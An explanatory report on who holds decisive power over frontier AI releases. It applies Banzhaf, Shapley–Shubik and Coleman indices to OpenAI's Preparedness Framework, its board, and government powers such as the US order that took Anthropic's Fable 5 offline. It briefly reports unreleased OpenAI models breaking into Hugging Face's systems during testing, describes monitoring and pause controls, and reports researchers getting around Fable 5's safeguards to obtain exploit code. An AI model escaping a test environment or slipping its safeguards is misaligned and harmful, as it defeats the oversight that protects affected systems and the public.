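# Who decides when a frontier AI release needs several approvals

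## What an approval chain is and how voting power is measured

An approval chain is the people and bodies whose consent, advice or silence affects whether a company releases an AI model, in the order they act. For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the chain may include technical reviewers, executives, a board committee, outside evaluators and governments. All of them have some say, but fewer can change the result, and an organisation chart often does not show which ones can. Political scientists and mathematicians have studied the same problem in parliaments, shareholder meetings and international bodies, and their measures of voting power apply to releases with little change.

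Suppose an invented company needs three approvals to release a model: from at least three of five reviewers, from the chief executive, and from a majority of a three-member board committee. A government agency has also tested the model and sent the company its findings, and the law lets the government restrict the model once it is on the market. The reviewers vote three to two in favour, the chief executive signs off, and the committee votes three to nil in favour. The agency advises the company to wait, but the company releases the model.

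The chief executive could have stopped the release by saying no. So could any one of the three reviewers who voted yes, because the panel would then have split two in favor and three against. No single committee member could have stopped it, since two yes votes would have remained and two are enough. The agency did in effect say no, but the model was released anyway.

An approver is decisive when changing that one vote changes the outcome, and here four of the nine voters were decisive. If the reviewers had voted five to nil, none of them would have been decisive under the same rules. A single round of voting is therefore a poor guide to who holds power. The measures below are based on every possible combination of votes.

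### Advice, decision, oversight and later restriction

Measuring voting power starts with identifying who has a vote. An adviser, such as the agency in the invented case, gives a view that the decision-makers may ignore. An approver has a formal say, which means that under the rules, its answer determines whether the release goes ahead for at least some combinations of the others' answers. An overseer monitors how others decide and may demand documents or even dismiss the chief executive, but the release does not require its consent. A body with a power of later restriction can order the company to limit or withdraw a model already in use.

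The same body can hold several of these roles, and its name doesn't show which ones. A board committee that hears about a launch a week later is overseeing it, but the same committee would be deciding if it had a vote the week before. A participant is deciding if changing their answer, with everyone else's held fixed, would change whether the rules allow the release. If this isn't true for any combination of the other answers, the participant has no voting power, and game theorists call them a dummy.

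Advice can still matter a great deal. A chief executive who always follows the safety team's advice has in practice handed the decision to that team. But the team's influence lasts only while the chief executive keeps following the advice, and it works through the chief executive's vote, so a calculation of voting power based on the rules will assign all of that influence to the chief executive.

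### Weights, quotas and winning groups

The theory starts from a yes-or-no vote. A group of voters is winning if the proposal passes when exactly those voters say yes, and losing otherwise. *Weighted Simple Games and the Topology of Simplicial Complexes* (Brooks, Šarčević and Volić, 2022) gives the standard conditions: the empty group loses, the group of all voters wins, and a winning group stays winning when another voter joins it. For a release, the last condition means that an extra approval can never block a model that would have been released without it.

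This model allows only yes or no, but real approvers sometimes say nothing. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) note in *Voting Power Measurement* that when a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council abstains, the effect differs from both a yes and a no. Anyone analysing a release therefore has to find out how silence is counted. If five days of silence from the board committee counts as consent, the voting game is different from one in which silence blocks the release, even with the same three people on the committee.

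In a weighted vote, each voter has a weight, and the proposal passes when the weights in favour add up to at least a fixed number, called the quota. Not every yes-or-no vote has this form. Brooks and colleagues cite the United States legislative system as a standard exception. A chain of several stages usually has to be written as a nested vote, in which each voter is itself a voting body.

Voting weight is a bad measure of power. If the quota is 51 and A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, the winning groups are A with B, A with C, and all three together. B and C together have 50 votes, one short of the quota. B and C therefore have equal power, because each can complete a majority with A and neither can win without A. The textbook chapter *Calculating Corruption* gives the same kind of example with shareholders. The quota is 103 and the weights are 101, 97 and 2, so the second shareholder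 has more than 48 times as many shares as the third but no more power.

Voters with unequal weights can also have equal power. In an example from Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2021), in *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power*, three voters hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the weight, and the quota is 51. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can pass it alone, so all three have the same power. A voter with substantial weight can also have no power. *Calculating Corruption* gives the 1965 votes on the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, as 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with 58 needed to pass. Any two of the three largest districts could reach 58, but one of them with all three smaller districts could reach only 56 at most. The district with 21 votes therefore held 18 per cent of the total but could never change a result.

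### Banzhaf power

Only the winning groups matter, so smaller numbers can replace 50, 49 and 1. A quota of 3 with weights of 2, 1 and 1 has the same winning groups. For example, the chair of a release panel, A, could have two votes, and reviewers B and C could have one each. Three voters can form eight groups.

| Voting yes | Votes | Result | Members whose "no" would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
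| nobody | 0 | fails | – |
| A | 2 | fails | – |
| B | 1 | fails | – |
| C | 1 | fails | – |
| B, C | 2 | fails | – |
| A, B | 3 | passes | A, B |
| A, C | 3 | passes | A, C |
| A, B, C | 4 | passes | A |

A is decisive in three winning groups, B in one and C in one. For each voter, the other two can vote in four ways, so dividing each count by four gives Banzhaf powers of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. In general, a voter who is decisive in *s* winning groups among *n* voters has Banzhaf power *s*/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is the probability that the voter is decisive when, as Kurz and colleagues put it, all the others vote yes or no with equal probability and independently of one another.

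Banzhaf power treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although reviewers don't vote at random. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting*, defends this assumption as a statement about rights, because every member is free to vote either way and an analysis of the rule alone gives no reason to treat one combination as likelier than another. Using real probabilities would instead measure actual power, which is often more useful to know but changes whenever the people or the model under review change. A Banzhaf power of 3/4 for the chair therefore describes the panel's rules and does not forecast how often the chair will decide the outcome.

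Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, worked out the idea in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. He measured power by how far a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. In the example, A is on the winning side in seven of the eight possible votes, which is 3/8 above one half. Today's measure doubles that to 3/4, as Penrose himself did in 1952. According to Felsenthal and Machover, the voting-power literature hardly mentioned him until the late 1990s. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, rediscovered the idea in 1965 while criticising weighted voting in legislatures. At first he only counted the combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome, and he used probability in later papers.

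### The Shapley–Shubik index

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) had already presented another measure, taken from game theory. If the voters join the yes side one at a time, exactly one of them, the pivotal voter, turns a losing group into a winning one. The index is the share of all possible joining orders in which a given voter is pivotal. For the panel with quota 3, there are six orders.

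| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 3, 4 | B |
| A, C, B | 2, 3, 4 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley–Shubik powers are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Shapley–Shubik powers always add up to 1, but Banzhaf powers need not. Here the Banzhaf powers add up to 5/4, and dividing each by that total gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which still differ from the Shapley–Shubik figures.

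The gap comes from how the two measures count groups. A is decisive when B alone has said yes, when C alone has, and when both have. Banzhaf power counts these equally, as three cases out of four. Among the orders, the case where both have already joined appears twice (B then C, or C then B) and the other two appear once each. A is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the chances that none, one or two of the others are already in favour are 1/3 each. When the others vote independently and are equally likely to say yes or no, those chances are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

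The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik measures often give similar results. Brooks and colleagues work through an example with five voters, weights of 1 to 5 and a quota of 8. The strongest voter has 10/26 of the total Banzhaf power, about 38 per cent, and a Shapley–Shubik index of 40 per cent. Both measures rate the voter with weight 2 no higher than the voter with weight 1. But Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) found striking differences between the measures when there are very many small voters. The two measures also rest on different reasoning, even when their results are close.

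Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two kinds of voting power: influence over what the body does, and the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Banzhaf power measures the first, and the Shapley–Shubik index, as its inventors derived it, measures the second. A release looks much more like an action than a prize, because the model either reaches the public or stays inside the company, and the consequences fall on approvers, opponents and outsiders alike. Banzhaf power is therefore the better default here.

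The sociologist James Coleman rejected the prize model for most collective decisions, but he allowed that delegations at a party convention may share out offices after backing the winner. An approver who trades consent for a bigger budget is doing something similar. Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the index also measures influence if the voters act, in Felsenthal and Machover's description, like identical clones. A panel whose members have all read the same test report comes close to this, which is a reason to calculate both measures.

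### Power to prevent and power to initiate

A single figure for influence mixes two abilities, stopping a proposal and getting one through. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, which he published in its final form in 1971, took them apart. Let *W* be the number of winning groups and *s*, as before, the number in which the voter is decisive. Then:

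- power to prevent = *s*/*W*, the share of winning groups that would lose if the voter left;
- power to initiate = *s*/(2ⁿ − *W*), the share of losing groups that would win if the voter joined;
- power of the whole body to act = *W*/2ⁿ, the share of all possible votes that end in a yes.

In the panel with quota 3, there are three winning groups and five losing ones. A's power to prevent is 3/3, or 1, and its power to initiate is 3/5. For B and C, the figures are 1/3 and 1/5. A can stop every release but cannot force one, because it has two votes and needs three. Leech notes that the United States is in the same position in the International Monetary Fund, whose voting rules guarantee it a veto over certain decisions. It has full power to prevent those decisions, but its power to initiate them may be quite small. Leech also shows that Banzhaf power is the harmonic mean of the power to prevent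 and the power to initiate. For A, the harmonic mean of 1 and 3/5 is 3/4, which matches its Banzhaf power.

The two abilities are equal under a simple majority, but the distinction between them matters a lot under other quotas, as the example of three equal approvers under three rules shows.

| Approvals needed | Power of the body to act | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Prevent | Initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
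| any one of three | 7/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1 |
| two of three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/7 |

The Shapley–Shubik index is the same in every row. Banzhaf power differs under majority rule but is 1/4 in both the first and last rows. Under the first rule any one approver can release the model, while under the last any one can block the release. Only Coleman's two measures capture this difference, which is the one that matters to someone worried about a premature release.

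Coleman's formulas also show changes that the other figures don't. Suppose three reviewers must all agree, and the company then adds a fourth while still asking for three approvals. Each original reviewer's share of the total falls from 1/3 to 1/4, although the chance of being decisive rises from 1/4 to 3/8. Felsenthal and Machover use these numbers to warn against reading shares as power. A safety reviewer would care more about the power to prevent, which falls from 1 to 3/5 under Coleman's formulas because no reviewer has a veto anymore.

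The two abilities also swap roles once the model is released. Before release, the model stays inside the company by default, so whoever wants to stop it only has to withhold consent. Afterwards it stays on the market unless whoever wants it withdrawn can get a decision through. In Coleman's own example, as Leech retells it, any one farmer beside a stream can decide alone to pollute it, but stopping the pollution or cleaning it up would probably need a majority.

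A government or board committee that can restrict or withdraw a model only after its release has to initiate action rather than prevent it. Suppose a company requires all three committee members to agree to a release, and also requires all three to agree to a withdrawal. Any member can then block either decision. The most cautious member could veto the release, but once the model is out, that member's power to initiate a withdrawal is only 1/7.

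## Listing the approvers inside the company

None of these calculations can start without a list of voters and the rule each one votes under. Few AI companies publish voting rules for releases, so an analyst has to piece the list together from company announcements, press reports and safety frameworks. A safety framework is the document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Seven entries for each body are enough to place it in the calculation:

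- Who appoints its members, and for how long. A reviewer whom the chief executive can replace next year has the same vote on paper as one with a secure seat, but may not use it the same way.
- What triggers its review. A body has no power over a release that never reaches it.
- What evidence it receives, and who writes that evidence.
- Its quota, including what happens after a tie or when nobody answers.
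- Whether its word binds or only advises.
- Who can overrule it, and in which direction. Someone who can turn a yes into a no holds a veto. Someone who can also turn a no into a yes can release the model without the body's consent.
- What the company has left unpublished. A missing rule enters the calculation as an assumption, and it is worth trying more than one.

It helps to fill in these entries for each decision as well as each body, because the same people can make the final decision on one matter and only advise on another.

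### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI has published enough to fill in most of the entries. The main document is the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold when it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

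The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of OpenAI leaders from across the company who review the evidence before a release. "OpenAI Leadership" appoints its members and chair. Appendix B of the framework defines that term as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The framework does not include the members' names, their number, or a rule on dismissing a member early.

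A review starts when OpenAI plans a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- agentic systems, which act on their own to complete tasks, if they substantially extend the capability frontier, even when only employees use them;
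- a significant change in the conditions of use for an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
- updates and smaller copies that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

When it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework, the SAG makes the final decision, so it is an approver in its own right on that question.

The SAG works from two reports. One of them, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The SAG considers these scores but makes its own judgement. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside specialists.

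The Safeguards Report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The SAG also considers what other companies have already released. It may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but it does not have to.

After reading both reports, the SAG can recommend the release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. OpenAI does not list a plain recommendation against release as a possible outcome. It also expects the SAG to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

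OpenAI has not published a quota for the SAG, but the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". This may give the chair all the formal voting power, even if the chair decides only when the members fail to agree. A unanimous decision would match the chair's view because the chair is a member, and the chair would choose the result when the members were split. The other members would therefore be dummies, meaning their votes would never change the result, however many of them there were. They would have formal power only if a majority could bind the chair, and OpenAI has published no such rule.

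OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on releases, but leadership decides. Leadership may approve or reject the SAG's recommendation, or decide without the SAG taking part. OpenAI says the SAG cannot "filibuster", so a late or missing recommendation doesn't hold up a release.

The case for treating the SAG as an adviser is stronger than the case for treating it as having a veto. Appendix B explicitly allows leadership to accept "any residual risks", and the introduction explicitly allows it to reject the SAG's recommendations. A veto has to be inferred. Under the framework, a model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and the SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do, so a negative finding would block the release if the SAG's assessment were final.

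Overruling the SAG could still be awkward for a chief executive, who would have to argue that the safeguards were good enough or else depart from a published commitment. Staff might well find out, since employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The public might not, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but doesn't list the SAG's recommendation among the things it will disclose.

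### OpenAI's leadership and board

The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision. OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes the same arrangement, in which the SAG gives guidance and leadership decides. Whoever makes the decision also appoints the advisers and provides the resources for safeguards. Appendix B doesn't require OpenAI to announce whom the chief executive has designated, so an analyst can be sure that one person decides but not who it is. The appendix also doesn't prevent the chief executive from designating the SAG's chair.

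The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of OpenAI's board of directors, oversees leadership. OpenAI gives it "visibility into processes", and it can review decisions and require reports. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". The committee could persuade the board to act, but Appendix B gives it no power to stop a release itself.

The board's power is harder to record, because OpenAI has not published what triggers a review, how many directors must agree to a reversal, or whether the board has to learn of a decision before the model is out. These gaps make a large difference to the result. Take an invented board of three directors:

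| Assumption about the board | Chief executive's Banzhaf power | Each director's Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|
| It never reviews a release | 1 | 0 |
| It reviews every release, and all three must agree to reverse the decision | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| It reviews every release, and two of three can reverse the decision | 0 | 1/2 |

In the middle row, the chief executive's decision stands unless all three directors oppose it. The directors can vote in eight ways, two of them unanimous, so the chief executive decides the outcome in the other six. In the last row, a majority of the board decides, whatever the chief executive's position. The published text is compatible with all three rows.

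The first row probably fits an ordinary release best. The board may have the stronger legal position, but Appendix B doesn't require it to vote, and if the directors do nothing, the chief executive's decision stands.

### The framework for regulators

A second OpenAI document relevant to releases, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

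The two frameworks differ in threshold and scope, so a release could raise a risk that counts under only one of them. The newer one covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the older one's thousands of casualties. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

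The newer framework adds a rule that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. OpenAI does not name the person who judges what is acceptable, and it refers readers back to Appendix B for details of deployment governance. Based on the published text, the chief executive or a designated person still decides.

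OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the European Union, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI does not specify whether the board has the right to refuse a release there, which would make it an approver for that market rather than only an overseer.

The document also places the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, while the 2025 text refers only to the "OpenAI Board of Directors". The power to reverse decisions probably now lies with the Foundation's board as well, but neither framework confirms it.

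The list should also include anyone who can change the approval rules, because they could remove an approval requirement. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision process. The chief executive can therefore approve changes to the rules that limit their own authority, though the board can reverse that decision, as it can other decisions.

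Seven parties may propose changes to the newer framework: the SAG, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs to stay current. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days. OpenAI does not say that either body must consent.

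### Whether the 2026 rewrite changed who decides

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The immediate reasons were that unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in its statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The statement described new monitoring, alignment work and security, but no change in who approves a release.

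The replacement does not appear to have come out by mid-November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version for the definition of Critical. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI described its methods again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Chinese news summary of that post, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes safety cases, isolated training environments and a control that can stop research models within 35 seconds, but mentions no new approver.

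OpenAI published a different framework on 16 September, which governs how the company discloses cases in which its models have behaved in unintended ways, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide which of those cases need further investigation, but the framework gives them no vote on a release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports agreements that give four outside evaluators access for assessment, but also no vote on a release.

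On this evidence, the decision rules of April 2025 are still in force. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached it before the update. Under the framework, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. No approver has to vote for that halt, but someone has to declare that the standard now exists. Appendix B reserves all final decisions for leadership, so the chief executive presumably makes that declaration too.

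The August statement gave more people the power to stop work during training and testing. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, OpenAI's leadership can release a model without hearing from the SAG.

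OpenAI has not said publicly whether one team can order the pause or all three must agree. Either way, the power covers training and testing, and the statement mentions no similar power over releases.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

Another dispute in August 2026 concerned the people who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin worried that no single team could now see the whole picture.

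OpenAI disputed the account the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added this response to the article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

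CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* carried the same story, but it also relied on the Financial Times, so it isn't independent confirmation. Both sides accept that different leaders are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. OpenAI's description of the reporting line doesn't settle this, since several leaders can report to the same executive without working as one unit.

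Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the original version from December 2023, the team did the research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and combined the results in regular reports to the SAG. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still described it as the team that identified and measured frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks. Appendix B of the current framework gives the team no role in deciding, and the 2026 governance framework lists the head of preparedness only as one of the people who may propose changes to it.

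Whichever account is right, the SAG still recommends and the chief executive still decides, but the evidence that reaches them may have changed. A single team can notice that a model's cyber skills would help it get around the safeguards against biological misuse. If separate leaders write different parts of the assessment, someone has to combine them, and OpenAI has not published who does.

### Anthropic and the other companies

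Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in a February 2026 update. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe.

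A commitment to pause affects the list of approvers even though it gives nobody a vote. While the commitment applies, the company must stop once the condition is met, whatever the approvers prefer, so the important power is declaring that the condition has been met. Once the commitment is gone, the company pauses only if the people in charge choose to. Anthropic's change therefore gave more discretion to whoever makes its decisions about development.

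OpenAI has kept its instruction to halt at the Critical level, but it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The framework does not assign these judgements to a particular body, so they too appear to fall to the chief executive.

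The list has to show the Long-Term Benefit Trust separately from Anthropic's board, because a right to elect directors is not a vote on a release. Trustees with that right can change who will judge future models, but they can stop the model under review only if the directors they elected agree to act and have the power to do so. A right to be informed or consulted does not give trustees a vote either.

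The rule for amending the trust's terms matters just as much, because shareholders who can change the terms without the trustees' agreement can take away the trustees' influence. The entry for "who can overrule it" should therefore name anyone who can reverse a particular decision, as well as whoever can amend the terms and the majority they need.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta each need their own entries, because companies can share terms, risk criteria and reporting practices but have different rules about who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists accountability, in the form of internal and external oversight, among the elements that companies' policies share. But METR stresses that each policy is unique. Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI based its criteria for choosing which risks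 to track partly on Meta's framework, and its two reports to the SAG resemble an Anthropic practice.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the published frameworks leave providers discretion at key decision points, and that most providers have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. It also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The assessment dates from December 2025, so companies' rules may have changed since. Its findings still suggest checking whether any "oversight" a framework mentions includes the power to stop a release.

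### The entries for OpenAI

The table lists OpenAI's rules as of mid-November 2026. "Not published" means OpenAI gives no rule in its two frameworks or its August statement. SSC is the Safety and Security Committee, and "chief executive" includes a designated person.

| Decision | Recommender | Decider | Overseer | Published quota | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an unclear case falls under the Preparedness Framework | not published | SAG | SSC | the chair settles it | leadership can decide without the SAG |
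| Whether to release a model | SAG | chief executive | SSC | one person | the board may reverse |
| Whether to reverse a release decision | not published | board | not published | not published | not published |
| Whether to release in the EU | SAG | chief executive, under Appendix B | board of OpenAI Ireland | one person | any power of the Irish board: not published |
| Whether to change the Preparedness Framework | SAG | chief executive | SSC | one person | the board may reverse |
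| Whether to change the Frontier Governance Framework | any of seven listed parties | legal department determines which updates are needed | SSC and board of OpenAI Ireland | not published | not published |
| Whether to pause training or testing after a critical alert | monitoring system raises the alert | safety, security and research teams | not published | not published | not published |

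## Listing the governments and outside bodies that can stop a release

A chief executive can have the last word inside a company and still not have it overall. In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model on a Tuesday and switched it off for every customer on the Friday, because the US government had restricted who could use it. Governments and outside evaluators need entries in the list of approvers too, and their powers come in four kinds:

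- Consent required before release: the company may not release the model until the body agrees.
- Early access without consent: the body can test the model beforehand and report what it finds, but the company may release it anyway.
- Power to restrict after release: the US government used this power against Anthropic.
- Audit or reporting: the body receives documents or inspects the company's conduct. It may be able to fine the company for breaking the rules, but it can't stop the model.

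These powers differ in what happens if the body does nothing. Where the law requires the body's consent, the company cannot release the model, but in the other three cases it can. One government can hold several of these powers through different agencies, so a single entry for a whole country will usually be wrong.

### Approval regulation

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a government body has examined evidence about it and agreed, which gives that body a veto. Medicines are the usual model. In the United States, a company with a new drug must run trials and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse permission. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe two parts to the system, a required minimum of experiments and a licence that depends at least partly on the results.

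The case for letting governments stop a release rests partly on incentives. A company collects the revenue from a release, while many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not its customers, so it may accept more risk than the public would. Some releases also can't be undone. Once a company has published a model's weights, an order to withdraw the model comes too late because other people have copies. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls security review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

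One objection is that the product is hard to define. A drug is the same compound in every packet, but a developer can change what a model does after testing by training it further or altering its safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and it isn't obvious whether a regulator should approve them together or separately. De Mooy notes that a threshold based on the computing power used in training, as in the European Union's AI Act, can miss changes made afterwards.

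Testing is a harder problem. A drug trial estimates how often a drug helps and harms, but nobody has a comparable trial for the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid. Carpenter and Ezell cite this deep uncertainty about harms as one reason drug-style approval fits AI poorly.

Delay also has drawbacks. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI complained that government control of access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. And approval at release comes too late for some risks. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so a regulator's veto over releases would not have prevented the break-in.

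That last objection is an argument for requiring approval earlier, before training or internal use. The testing problem is more serious, because a regulator without reliable tests will either approve nearly everything or block models on weak evidence. Carpenter and Ezell think better evaluations and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help with some of these difficulties.

### Executive Order 14409

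The United States has no regulation that requires approval for AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for early access instead. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. The Director bases the decision on classified tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations.

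A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to select those partners. The partner release may come well before the public launch.

Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from using section 3 as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". It does not limit their powers under other laws, so companies may still need permission. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. A company that faced a licence requirement under export law could therefore get little help from section 3(c).

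The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. On 4 August, Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised it without disclosing the test metrics or reporting requirements. De Mooy wrote the next day that the White House meant to keep the framework secret. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered but can't check for itself, because the government has published no criteria.

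The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, does some testing under separate agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before deployment. These give CAISI early access to models but no right to stop a release. However, the Commerce Department also administers export controls, so CAISI's findings can reach an official who can restrict a model.

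### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Fable 5 and helped test its safeguards in the weeks before its release.

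At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

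The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

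#### Who decided, and under what law

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described applying one to the use of an AI model as unprecedented in export-control law.

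Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June. Commerce relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The essay's two main doubts are whether the first provision covers the order and whether using a model counts as an export at all. The provision applies to particular countries and uses, but the order applied to foreign nationals from everywhere, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Under the rules, an export to a foreign national inside the United States requires a "release" of technology, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer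 without seeing the model's weights or code.

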